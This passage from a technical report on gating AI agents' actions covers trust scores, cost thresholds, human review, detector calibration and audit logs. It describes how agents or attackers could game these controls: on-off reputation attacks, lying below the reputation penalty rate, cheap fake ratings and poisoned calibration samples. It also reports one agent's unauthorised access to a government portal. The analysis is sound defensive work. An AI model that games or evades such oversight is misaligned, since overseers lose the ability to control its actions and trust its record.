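Capping the total only partly prevents a weighted sum from hiding a low score. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) rate an agent's completed runs on ten scales and combine the scores in a weighted sum. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so an agent that scores zero on security and full marks elsewhere would total 92 out of 100. To prevent this, they cap the total at 30 if security or either of two other scores is 29.9 or lower. But an agent with a security score of 30 avoids the cap and can still total 94.4. They also say the weights still need to be calibrated against evidence.

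Bradatsch and colleagues instead give the user, the device and the connection separate scores, each of which must exceed the threshold. But within the user's score, good evidence can still offset bad, so a separate score does not make every check on the user mandatory. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, Alice enters her password correctly after five failed attempts. The algorithm assigns 0.2 to the belief that she is trustworthy, 0.6 to disbelief and 0.2 to uncertainty, then counts half of the uncertainty in her favour, which gives a score of 0.3. The threshold is the estimated probability that access will cause damage, here 0.1, so she passes the user check even though a score of 0.3 means she is more likely untrustworthy than not.

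### Combining signals by likelihood ratios

For the signals that remain in the score, the company still needs a way to choose the weights. A weight of 0.2 has no meaning outside its formula, whereas a likelihood ratio is something the company can try to measure:

likelihood ratio = share of harmful requests that trigger the signal / share of legitimate requests that trigger it

To update the estimate, the gate multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio:

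new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

At the invented company, the odds that a request is harmful start at 1 to 9,999. The hypothetical detector's behaviour flag has a ratio of 95 (95% divided by 1%), so the odds for a flagged request are 95 to 9,999. That is a probability of about 0.9%, which matches the earlier precision.

Suppose a second signal checks whether someone has opened a work ticket for the release. A ticket is missing for 50% of harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones, so the ratio is 10. If the two signals are independent, the odds rise to 950 to 9,999, a probability of about 8.7%. The signals are independent if, among harmful requests and among legitimate ones separately, knowing one signal doesn't help predict the other. If the second signal always fires when the first does, it adds nothing.

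Most real signals overlap to some degree. What matters is how often the second signal fires among requests that the first has already flagged. Unusual but legitimate releases may often lack a ticket, for example because engineers make them in a hurry. If a ticket is missing for 40% of the flagged legitimate requests, the ratio falls to 50/40, or 1.25:

| Second signal on a flagged request | Ratio | Probability of harm |
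|---|---|---|
| Does not fire (independent signal) | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| Fires, but only repeats the first | 1 | 0.9% |
| Fires, and partly overlaps with the first | 1.25 | 1.2% |
| Fires, and is independent | 10 | 8.7% |

If the signals are independent, both flag only about five or six requests a day, compared with 101 for the behaviour flag alone. A person could review those five or six first, but they include only about half of the harmful requests.

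A gate that combines signals can easily count the same evidence twice. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, tested a scanner for agent skills that matches known patterns and traces how data flows. The data-flow rule fired 44 times on malicious skills, always on ones that pattern matching had already caught. The scanner nevertheless treats the two findings as independent and raises the severity to critical. Raising it could be justified if the data-flow rule rarely fired on harmless skills that pattern matching had wrongly flagged. But the test contained no wrongly flagged skills, so we can't tell from it whether the data-flow rule adds anything.

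If the company adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, the result is also a weighted sum, but here the weights come from error rates. In base 10, the starting odds contribute −4.00, the behaviour flag 1.98 and the missing ticket 1.00. The total is −1.02, which again corresponds to a probability of 8.7%.

This sum still lets reassuring signals offset bad ones, so required checks have to stay outside it. Suppose half of all harmful requests have an invalid signature, and so do 0.1% of legitimate ones, mostly because of expired certificates. The ratio is 500, which gives a probability of harm of just 4.8%. Reassuring signals could lower it further, but the gate should still deny the file.

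The ratios are also hard to measure. The company can count how often a signal fires on ordinary requests, but it has only about 30 harmful requests a month and may not notice most of them. It will probably have to use staged attacks instead. If real attacks trigger the behaviour flag only half the time, the flag's ratio is 50 rather than 95.

*AgentTrust* (2026), a system that intercepts agents' tool calls, uses constants instead. Its confidence is 0.80 if either a risk pattern or a policy violation appears, 0.95 if both do, and 0.97 if an alert covers several actions. The constants come from an internal benchmark and put stronger evidence above weaker evidence, so they are reasonable for ranking, but they aren't probabilities of harm. At the invented company's base rate, an 80% probability of harm would require a likelihood ratio of about 40,000.

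### How researchers have tested trust scores

*Trust Quantification on Zero Trust Architecture* (Nam, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey in IEEE Access, reviewed 50 studies of trust scoring. Half used a weighted sum, and the rest used methods such as fuzzy logic, Bayesian models and machine learning. The studies often used artificial data, and 68% built their own simulations. The survey attributes this to a lack of public data that covers users, devices, surroundings and context together. Still, researchers who simulate both the normal work and the attacks have a lot of influence over how well their score performs.

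The survey scored each study from 0 to 2 on how well it followed each of NIST's zero-trust principles. The average was 1.9 for expressing trust in suitably fine grades, but only 1.1 for repeating the evaluation after the first decision and 0.6 for improving the model as new data arrive. Even 0.6 may be too high, because every machine-learning model got at least one point on the grounds that someone could retrain it.

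One reviewer assigned all the marks, so nobody knows how closely a second reviewer would have agreed, though the survey publishes its criteria and scores for others to check. The gap between 1.9 and 0.6 is probably too wide to be explained by one person's leniency, but smaller differences deserve little weight. The marks also measure agreement with principles, so a study could score well even if its method stops few attacks.

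Speed is a weak reason to prefer weighted sums to the method of Bradatsch and colleagues, although Nam and colleagues suggest it is part of why weighted sums are popular. In a test with 64 parallel senders, decisions took 296 milliseconds with a simple sum and 294 with the separate scores. Most of that time went to fetching data and network traffic, and the calculation took at most 40 microseconds. Choosing the weights and the threshold was harder. Most of the earlier work that Bradatsch and colleagues reviewed used fixed weights without explaining them, and eleven of the works they cite did not define the threshold.

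### Four trust levels for agent skills

Bhardwaj's scanner, SkillFortify, also has a trust score, with the same weights as the example at the start of this section. Provenance and the scan result count for 0.3 each, and community use and past security record for 0.2 each. The total determines a skill's level:

| Score | Level |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | L0, unsigned |
| 0.25 to below 0.50 | L1, signed |
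| 0.50 to below 0.75 | L2, community verified |
| 0.75 or more | L3, formally verified |

The formula assigns levels by total score alone, so a skill can reach a level without the kind of evidence its name suggests. An unsigned skill that nobody has used can get 0.3 for a clean scan and, if having no history counts as clean, 0.2 for a clean record. That total of 0.5 makes it "community verified". A signed, popular skill with a clean record needs a scan score of only 0.2 out of 1 to reach 0.76 and become "formally verified". Requiring specific checks for each level, such as passing the formal analysis for L3, would prevent both results.

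The experiments don't support the cut-offs either. Bhardwaj tested the score on ten constructed scenarios and confirmed that good evidence never lowers it. The formula guarantees this because no weight is negative, so the test shows only that the software implements the formula correctly. When he tried 100 random sets of weights, a skill's score typically varied by about 13% of its average, so the choice of weights alone could easily move a skill that averages 0.7 across the 0.75 cut-off. The main benchmark, with 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, tested the scanner and not the levels.

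To justify the cut-offs, someone would have to assign levels to a large number of real skills and later count how many at each level were harmful. The harmful share should fall clearly from one level to the next. An easier first step would be to compute the levels for the 540 benchmark skills, although the artificial ones have no real users or history.

*KYA* (2026) uses similar cut-offs of 30, 60 and 85, on a scale where higher scores mean higher risk. Customers may lower the 85 cut-off for critical risk but not raise it. This rule stops them from loosening the default, but it isn't evidence that 85 is the right default. In the paper's example, an agent that triages loans scores 61, so it needs closer review. Eight of those points come from delegating work to a riskier agent, and without them it would get only standard monitoring.

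### Scores that decay with time

Old evidence is often worth less than new evidence, so many schemes reduce a score as time passes. SkillFortify uses exponential decay:

score after t days = starting score × e^(−0.01 × t)

The score halves about every 69 days without an update. A skill that starts at 0.85 drops out of L3 after about 13 days, out of L2 after 53 and out of L1 after 122. It is then labelled "unsigned" even though its signature may still be valid. Bhardwaj cites evidence that neglected packages become riskier after three to six months, and says a half-life of about 139 days would fit that evidence better than his default.

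An update triggers a new evaluation and resets the decay penalty. This rewards publishers for releasing trivial updates, and it also benefits a malicious update that passes the scan. It conflicts with waiting a few days before using a new release, because the penalty is smallest when nobody has had time to find a problem. The company could instead give each piece of evidence its own expiry time, as it does with the signed statements for a release.

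Decay can also erase bad evidence. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulated agents that rate each other's answers and choose whom to ask. A flagged agent received little work, its bad ratings faded, and other agents resumed using it until they flagged it again. When an action is consequential, each return could mean another loss. The company should let good evidence fade but keep a serious finding until a person clears it.

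The simulation also showed that saved scores can be out of date. The system calculated the decay whenever someone looked up a score, but stored the result only when a new rating arrived, so saved copies showed no decay until then. A gate should therefore calculate the score when it makes a decision.

### Past good conduct as credit

An attacker can exploit a score that rewards good conduct by behaving well until the agent's score is high enough for it to be allowed one harmful action. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, calls alternating between good and bad behaviour an on-off attack. The attacker may not have to build a good record, because taking over a company's long-serving agent also gives them that agent's record.

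*Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) updates an agent's score with a moving average:

new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × latest result

The value ρ determines how much past results count. If ρ is 0.9, an agent that starts with a perfect score still has 0.53 after six results of zero, and drops below 0.5 only after the seventh. The scheme can reject a bad skill immediately, but an agent's overall score falls slowly.

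In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system that several agents share, a long history makes the trust score even slower to change. Every agent starts with a score of 1.0, and the system blocks its writes and deletions below 0.3. Each piece of flagged content lowers the score by 0.03, but the penalty shrinks as the agent's record grows. By the published formula, a new agent could write about 27 flagged items in a row before the system blocks it, while an agent with 1,000 earlier signals and full trust could write about 290. The slower change protects good agents from occasional false alarms, but it also lets anyone who takes over an established agent write more flagged content before the system blocks it.

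Larger fixed penalties reduce how often an agent can lie without losing reputation, but they don't stop it from lying. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) analyses agents that file true and false reports. If both kinds count equally, an agent can lie in just under a third of its reports and keep its starting reputation indefinitely. If each false report counts five times, it can still lie in just under one report in 11. The paper shows that if penalties grow with each offence, an agent that lies at any steady rate keeps losing reputation.

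Credit earned at one task is weaker evidence still when the gate applies it to another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) tested a scheme in which an agent's record with notes counted slightly towards its score for phone tasks. For an agent with no phone record, the estimate was

estimate = (β × B × o) / (β × B) = o

where B is the number of note tasks, o the average result on them and β the share of credit that carries over. B and β cancel out, so one fabricated success with notes gives a perfect score for phone tasks, and limiting the number of note tasks has no effect. The company could add, say, ten imaginary phone results of 0.5 to the average. With β at 0.05, even 24 perfect note tasks would then raise the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.55.

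Outside ratings can be very cheap to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system for recording AI agents' identities and ratings on blockchains. On the cheapest blockchain in the study, one new rating could move an agent's score across a trust threshold of 90 at a median cost of $0.0027. The median agent on that blockchain had received payments worth 259 times that cost.

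A good record also gives an attacker more to steal if the gate uses it to raise limits. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that weighs the future value of its reputation against what it could take now. If 100 honest purchases of $10 earn a buying agent a limit of $50,000, an attacker can build the record for $1,000 and then steal $50,000. The company should therefore set each limit by what it can afford to lose, however long the agent's record is. It should also never let a good record replace a required check.

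## Setting the thresholds

A request that triggers the hypothetical behaviour flag has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful. The gate should allow, quarantine or deny it depending on how serious each possible mistake would be.

### Three responses and their costs

Let p be the probability of harm, which the gate gets by combining its signals. L is the loss from a false pass, C the cost of a false denial and r the cost of a review. If reviewers always reach the right answer, the expected costs are:

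- allow: p × L
- deny: (1 − p) × C
- quarantine and review: r

Review is cheaper than allowing when p exceeds r/L, and denial is cheaper than review when p exceeds 1 − r/C.

Suppose a false pass costs the invented company $20,000 on average, a false denial costs $500 in lost work, and a review costs $15, which is ten minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. The gate should then quarantine requests above 0.075% (15/20,000) and deny them above 97% (1 − 15/500):

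| Request | Probability of harm | Allow | Deny | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No behaviour flag | 0.0005% | $0.10 | $500 | $15 |
| Average, before any signal | 0.01% | $2 | $500 | $15 |
| Behaviour flag | 0.94% | $188 | $495 | $15 |
| Behaviour flag and missing ticket (independent) | 8.7% | $1,737 | $457 | $15 |

The behaviour flag therefore justifies quarantine but not denial. Even with both warning signs, denial costs about 30 times as much as a review.

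These conclusions don't require precise figures. When a request has only the behaviour flag, review is the cheapest response whenever L is above about $1,600 and C is above about $15, so managers can agree on what to do even if they disagree about whether a false pass costs $10,000 or $50,000.

The review cost, r, should include the cost of waiting. If a typical quarantine delays a release by two hours and each hour costs $25, r rises to $65, and reviews are worth their cost only above a threshold of about 0.33%.

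The formulas also support denying a file with an invalid signature, although its probability of harm in the earlier example was only 4.8%. An engineer can re-sign a legitimate file, so a false denial may cost just $10. Denial is then cheaper than a $15 review at any probability of harm.

### When nobody can review

Some requests can't wait for a person, for example because they arrive at night and are urgent. The gate then has to choose between allowing and denying, and denial is cheaper when

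p > C / (L + C)

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the same formula for decisions without review. At the invented company, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.4%, so the gate would allow a request with only the behaviour flag and deny one that also lacks a ticket. If L were $1 million, the threshold would be about 0.05%, and the gate would deny a request for the behaviour flag alone.

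When reviewers are available, a loss of $1 million also lowers the review threshold to 0.0015%, which is below the base rate of 0.01%. The company would have to review every request if it had no signals, but with the detector it can still allow unflagged requests, because their probability of harm is only about 0.0005%.

By the same formulas, a review is never worthwhile if it costs more than LC/(L + C), or about $488 with the original figures, because either allowing or denying the action would be cheaper.

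Bradatsch and colleagues propose a threshold that changes with the risk of each request. The requester needs more trust when the data are sensitive or the network is under attack. In the cost formulas, sensitive data increase L and an ongoing attack increases p. A company that uses these formulas shouldn't tighten its thresholds separately during an attack, because that would count the attack twice.

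### Reviewers who miss attacks

If reviewers wrongly approve a share m of the harmful requests they see, a review costs r + p × m × L. The thresholds become:

review if p > r / ((1 − m) × L)

deny if p > (C − r) / (C + m × L)

| Harmful requests that reviewers miss | Review above | Deny above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.075% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.083% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.15% | 4.6% |
| 86.4% | 0.55% | 2.7% |
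| 95% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

When reviewers are weak, the range in which a review is worthwhile shrinks at both ends. If a reviewer misses one attack in ten, the denial threshold falls from 97% to 19%, because the reviewer may approve an attack that causes a $20,000 loss.

The bottom two rows come from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 5% refusal rate, reviewing a request with the behaviour flag would cost $15 and prevent an expected loss of about $9, so allowing the request would be cheaper.

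Reviewers at a real company would probably do better. The testers worked in a study environment, with no system of their own to protect, and saw mostly routine prompts. Anthropic also used the study to support its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Such a check could be a cheap addition to human review if it rarely blocks legitimate commands, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it did so in this experiment.

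Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people examine some requests more closely than others. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts, although an Anthropic engineering article puts the rate for prompts at 7%. The comparison is loose because users often reject a plan just because they want something different. Still, it supports asking people to approve a whole release instead of each command in it.

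Reviewers also refuse legitimate requests. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated reviews of an environmental monitoring system that was right 92.7% of the time on its own. Accuracy rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time. Taking the reviewers' errors into account when choosing which cases to send them reduced the harm from poor reviews but did not eliminate it.

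*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar review rule for software that reads financial documents, but with a fixed error rate after review. That assumption is misleading for a gate, because a fixed rate of 1% would make it seem pointless to review any request with less than about a 1.1% chance of being an attack, even though reviewers can only approve an attack if the request is one. The company should measure m directly, for example by adding staged attacks to the review queue.

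### How much people can review

The 101 requests that the detector flags every day would take about 17 hours to review at ten minutes each. If the company has time for only 30 reviews a day, or five hours, it has to raise the detector's cut-off until only 30 requests are flagged. About one of these will be harmful and 29 will be false alarms, which is a false alarm rate of about 0.3% across the 9,999 legitimate requests.

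A higher cut-off usually misses more attacks. If the detection rate drops from 95% to 80% (an invented figure), the company expects to lose another $3,000 a day, while 71 fewer reviews save it $1,065. Paying for more review time would be cheaper, at least while reviewers stay alert.

When reviewers are short of time, they should take the requests for which a review saves the most. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends those with a probability closest to 50%. That is right if both mistakes cost the same. In general, an accurate review saves

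min(p × L, (1 − p) × C) − r

At the invented company, the saving peaks at about $473 for requests near 2.4%. For a request at 50%, the saving is only $235, because denying that request is already fairly cheap.

Sending more requests to tired reviewers can let more attacks through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending 64% of 125 test actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. The assumed fatigue produces this result, so the simulation doesn't show what share of actions real people should review. It does show why a company should account for fatigue when deciding how many actions to send for review.

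The cost formulas also treat each request separately. Darapaneni and colleagues add that an unreviewed error can spread when other unreviewed actions build on it. In one of their examples, the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, so the simple rule would allow everything. When the calculation includes the spread of errors, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. At the invented company, an unflagged request has an expected loss of ten cents, so errors would have to spread very widely before reviewing these requests was worth the cost.

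### Choosing a cut-off from legitimate requests

To keep the false alarm rate at 0.3%, the company needs to know how legitimate requests score. Conformal calibration sets the cut-off from a sample of them. The company scores n legitimate requests that it didn't use to build the detector, then compares each new request x with them:

u(x) = (1 + number of sample requests that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

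The gate flags a request x if u(x) is no higher than the target rate α. With 9,999 sample requests and a target of 0.3%, it flags x if at most 29 of the samples scored as high as x or higher.

The method works because, if all n + 1 requests come from the same source, a new legitimate request is equally likely to take any rank among them. Its chance of ranking in the top 0.3% is therefore at most 0.3%. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

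*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that u can only take values in steps of 1/(n + 1). A target of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 legitimate examples, since 1/(999 + 1) is 0.1%. With 998, u never gets that low, so the gate never flags anything.

#### Unlucky and contaminated samples

The minimum of 999 examples is uncomfortably small. Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only on average over all the samples a company might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how an unlucky sample shifts the result for every later request, so the error doesn't even out over time. With 999 examples and a target of 0.1%, there is a 5% chance that the true false alarm rate is above 0.3%. With 9,999 examples, there is a 5% chance that it is above about 0.16%.

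The sample may also contain attacks that nobody noticed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that this usually makes the test raise too few alarms. At the company's base rate, 999 supposedly legitimate requests have about a 10% chance of including a harmful one. If that request has the highest score in the sample, the gate will flag only requests that score higher. Checking the highest-scoring examples by hand before setting the cut-off takes little time and removes much of this problem.

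#### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but doesn't make the detector any better at finding attacks. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested it on filters for unwanted email, with a target of 1% and a sample of 2,000 legitimate messages:

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary cut-off | False alarms, conformal | Detection, ordinary cut-off | Detection, conformal |
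|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two language models gave only 11 and 10 different scores, so there were few places to put a cut-off. Averaging three GPT-4o runs produced 105 different scores and raised conformal detection to 73.2%. Coarse scores had a worse effect in *PrefixGuard* (2026), a warning system for agents, where 25 of 48 experimental runs raised no alert with a false alarm limit of 10%. A company should therefore check the detection rate at its chosen cut-off and reject the detector if the rate is too low.

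u is also easy to mistake for the probability of harm. Bista and colleagues suggest clearing requests with a u above 10%, sending lower ones to an analyst and then a specialist, and automatically blocking those at or below 0.5% if the block is reversible. This can make sense for email, where harmful messages are common. But at the invented company, a 0.5% cut-off would flag about 50 legitimate requests a day and at most one harmful request. A flagged request would therefore have at most about a 2% chance of being harmful, so it should be reviewed rather than blocked automatically.

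Calibrating on harmful examples instead could limit false passes, but few companies have enough examples. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), such a method blocks every request if the target false pass rate is below roughly 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmful examples. With 30 known attacks, a company couldn't guarantee a rate below about 3% without blocking everything.

### When behaviour shifts

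The false alarm guarantee fails if new legitimate requests differ from the sample. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set an agent guardrail's cut-offs so that it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. On new task templates and source formats, the same cut-offs flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. Chance can't plausibly explain this, since zero flags in 192 independent replies would normally mean a true rate below about 1.5%.

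*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts that try to make a model break its rules. With cut-offs set for 5% false alarms on a curated collection of prompts, one detector's false alarm rate on prompts from real users was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. Recalibrating on real prompts brought the rate down to between 3% and 5%. But on Llama 2 this cut average detection from about 97% to 57%, so the original detection rate had depended on an unintended number of false alarms. The sample should therefore come from the company's own agents in production, over several weeks that include busy periods such as the end of a month.

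According to Bista and colleagues, if the distribution of legitimate requests changes by a fraction ε, the false alarm rate can't exceed α + ε. Suppose the deployment agents start using a new tool in 1% of their requests, and the detector flags every one of these. The false alarm rate can then rise from 0.3% to about 1.3%, or from 30 to 130 false alarms a day. A change that looks minor to engineers can therefore give reviewers more than four times as many false alarms to check.

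### Introducing the gate in stages

In the tuning phase that Rose and colleagues expect, administrators adjust their criteria and weights, because few sets of rules are complete at first. Some accounts will lack access they need, while others will have rights they don't use. For the deployment agents, the company could proceed in this order:

1. Log what the gate would decide without enforcing it.
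2. Review the cases in which people disagree with the gate.
3. Enforce the decisions for one type of action.
4. Extend enforcement to other types, one at a time.
5. Recalibrate after every change of model or tools.

#### Logging and disagreements

Logging without enforcement (NIST calls it reporting-only mode) reveals mistakes before they interrupt anyone's work and provides legitimate requests for calibrating the thresholds. But with one harmful request a day, a 95% detection rate and accurate reviewers, each day without enforcement costs the company about $17,500 in expected losses, after subtracting the cost of the reviews. Rose and colleagues advise enforcing basic rules even during this period, such as denying requests that fail multi-factor authentication. The equivalent for the deployment agents is to require a valid signature from the start.

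Many disagreements will come from missing information rather than from the thresholds. NIST warns that a gate with incomplete information will often deny requests for that reason alone. Suppose the gate would have denied 400 releases a day in the first week, and 350 of them came from one old program without a provenance record. Adding the record would prevent most of those denials, whereas loosening a threshold to let the program through would weaken the gate for everything else.

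Engineers should also look at actions that the gate would have allowed but someone later stopped or reversed. These will be far rarer, and each may reveal a missing rule.

#### Enforcing and widening

NIST suggests starting with a low-risk process that affects a limited group of people. Releases to 1% of servers would be a good choice, since they are frequent and easy to reverse. The most dangerous actions would get automatic checks last, so people should keep approving every grant of access rights until then.

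The company should write down in advance the conditions for widening enforcement, because teams waiting for the gate's protection will want to move too early and teams it slows down will keep putting it off. For example, it could require two weeks with no more than 30 reviews a day and a false denial rate below 0.1%. By the earlier formula for zero alerts, showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent legitimate requests without a false denial.

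Enforcement can change an agent's behaviour. An agent whose request fails may try another way, producing sequences of calls that never appeared during the trial. The company should compare flag rates before and after each step, and be able to switch one type of action back to logging while enforcement continues for the others.

### Recalibrating after a change

Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the detector, including any prompt it uses, then collecting and scoring fresh legitimate examples before setting the new cut-off. The same procedure is needed when the deployed agents switch to a new model, even if the detector hasn't changed. The earlier guarantee doesn't cover new tools either. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies conformal calibration to tool calls, reports measured results but no guarantee for tools it hadn't calibrated on.

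Bista and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 of these examples and having people review every request until that many have been collected. An agent type that makes 50 requests a day would take 20 days to produce them, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. The company can shorten the wait by running the new model on past tasks in a test environment and using the results to set a provisional cut-off, but it should replace this with one based on real requests as soon as possible.

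Behaviour also shifts without a planned change, for instance when a provider updates a hosted model without notice. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* proposes measuring the shift and recalibrating when it is almost large enough for the old cut-off to exceed its limit. The number of flags is a simpler warning sign. If a gate that normally flags 30 requests a day flags 60 for several days, either the agents have changed or someone is attacking. An engineer needs to find out which before recalibrating, since a new sample taken during an attack would help the attacker's requests pass as normal.

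### Who should set the costs

Bradatsch and colleagues leave the values in their method to security experts. They are well placed to estimate p, but a poor choice to set L and C alone. People will blame them for a harmful release, while other teams suffer when work is refused, so security experts have a reason to set L high and C low. Engineers with a deadline have the opposite incentive.

At the invented company, the owner of the billing system could estimate L with help from finance and legal, and the teams that request releases could estimate C from past delays. One accountable manager would then approve both figures and record the reasons. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also says that such values should come from estimates or a documented policy process. Neither the agents nor anyone who is only trying to get a release through should be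 able to edit either figure.

Even careful people will disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and classify the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but the gap suggests that companies should decide openly how much risk to accept, rather than leave it to whoever is on duty.

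An average loss can also hide rare disasters. If 99 out of 100 harmful requests cost $1,000 each and the other costs $1.9 million, L is about $20,000. A large company can absorb an occasional $1.9 million loss, but a small one might go bankrupt, and expected cost doesn't capture that difference. It helps to split such actions into types with their own values of L, for example by separating releases that touch payment data from the rest.

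### Harms that resist pricing

Some losses, such as an injury or the exposure of medical records, have no accepted price. Other losses fall on people outside the company. If customers' data leaks, the company may count its fines and lost business but not the harm to customers, which would make L too low.

Refusing to name a price doesn't avoid the problem, because every review threshold implies one:

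implied L = r / review threshold

Managers who decline to price the exposure of medical records, but review only requests with a risk above 1%, are still treating an exposure as a $1,500 loss. Many would find that figure indefensible once they saw it, so calculating it is a useful check even for people who object to pricing such harms.

Another approach is to limit false passes and accept however many false alarms result. Turan looked for a cut-off that missed none of the dangerous actions in the test set, which deliberately included many hard cases. That cut-off also sent almost every safe action to a person. With real reviewers, that workload could itself cause false passes.

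For the most serious harms, it is therefore better to limit what the agent can do. A deployment agent doesn't need to read medical records to release a billing program. If it has no access to them, the company doesn't have to decide how likely a leak must be before someone reviews the request.

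## Auditing the gate

The company chose its thresholds using estimates of how often the gate and its reviewers make mistakes. To check those estimates, someone other than the gate's operators has to examine the gate's decisions, using records complete enough to reproduce each one.

### What a decision record holds

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent*, an opinion article, recommends recording the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. The policy layer should make and record the decision, because the model's own reasoning can't replace an independent check. Repeating a decision takes a little more information. For build 4812, the record might look like this (the details are invented):

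| Part | Content | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Agent 7, acting for the billing team's release manager, asks to release billing-4812 (with its hash) to all servers | Identifies the exact action and who is responsible for it |
| Time | 14:02:11 by the gate's clock | Expiry checks depend on it |
| Evidence | The signed statements, attestation result and behaviour score | The rule uses these facts |
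| State | Revoked certificates, releases so far today, any release freeze | The same request can get a different answer later |
| Versions | Policy 31, threshold set 12, detector 8 and its baseline, the agent's model | Any of them may have changed since |
| Result | Quarantine, because the behaviour score exceeded the cut-off | Gives the answer to compare |
| Override | Who overrode the result, when and why | Keeps the original result visible |

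In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, an auditor repeats the gate's checks on the signed statements, reapplies the recorded policy and verifies the log itself. If the auditor gets a different result, either the record is incomplete or the gate didn't follow its rules. The auditor needs the state saved at the time of the decision. If the gate allowed a release on Monday and a certificate authority revoked the certificate on Friday, an auditor who uses Friday's revocation list will wrongly conclude that the gate should have refused the release.

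Behaviour scores can be harder to reproduce. The company can rerun a detector it hosts, but a language model hosted by a provider may score the same input differently next time, or the provider may have retired it. The auditor can then only reapply the gate's rule to the recorded score.

The record also needs separate identities for the agent and the person it acts for. Duncan Greatwood points out in FedScoop that if an agent uses an employee's credentials, the log may show that the employee's account reached a system but not whether the employee or the agent was using the account.

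McMullen argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that governments should hold such records themselves instead of relying on the agent's supplier. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency concerned, learned of it from OpenAI on 10 September, 84 days later. Independent records would have let the agency check OpenAI's account, but they would have shortened the delay only if someone had been monitoring them.

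### Tamper-evident logs

Someone who caused a bad decision may want to change the record of it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the previous hash in each new one:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), record n)

If someone edits, deletes, inserts or reorders an old record, the later hashes no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute them all within seconds, and cutting off the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. So the company must regularly send the latest hash to someone the log's administrators don't control, such as an external auditor. If it does this every hour, an attacker can secretly rewrite only the records made since the last hash was sent, about 417 at the company's usual rate.

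Checking a single record takes much less computation with a Merkle tree, the structure of paired hashes behind Sigstore's public log, than with a hash chain. The company makes 3.65 million decisions a year. Proving that a January record belongs to a hash chain requires recomputing every later link, while a Merkle tree proof needs only about 22 hashes (704 bytes) and doesn't reveal the other records. A similarly short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. Auditors should also compare the final hashes they receive, since a dishonest operator could show each of them a different log.

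Both kinds of log protect only what the gate has written to them. If the test service signed a false result, the log will preserve that false result unchanged. An action that bypassed the gate leaves no entry in the log, and TRACE records have the same gap.

Numbering requests at the enforcement point helps find records that disappear afterwards, but not requests that never arrived. To find those, the company needs to compare its log with a source the gate doesn't control, such as bank statements for payments or the cloud provider's list of access changes. If the provider lists 212 grants of access in a month and the log has only 209, someone has to account for the other three.

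### Measuring false denials

Repeating a decision shows whether the gate followed its rules, but the rules may be wrong for the case. If the gate refuses a legitimate release because a certificate has expired, it has applied the policy correctly and still made a false denial. Reviewers should record separately whether the decision followed the policy and whether the action was legitimate.

People may eventually notice the damage when the gate allows a harmful action, but they don't see what a denied action would have done, so independent reviewers have to judge a sample of requests. The reviewers shouldn't have written the rules or handled the original requests, and they should see allowed and denied requests mixed together without the gate's decisions. They can also run a denied release in an isolated copy of production, which would reveal a crash but perhaps not a backdoor that stays inactive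 for a month.

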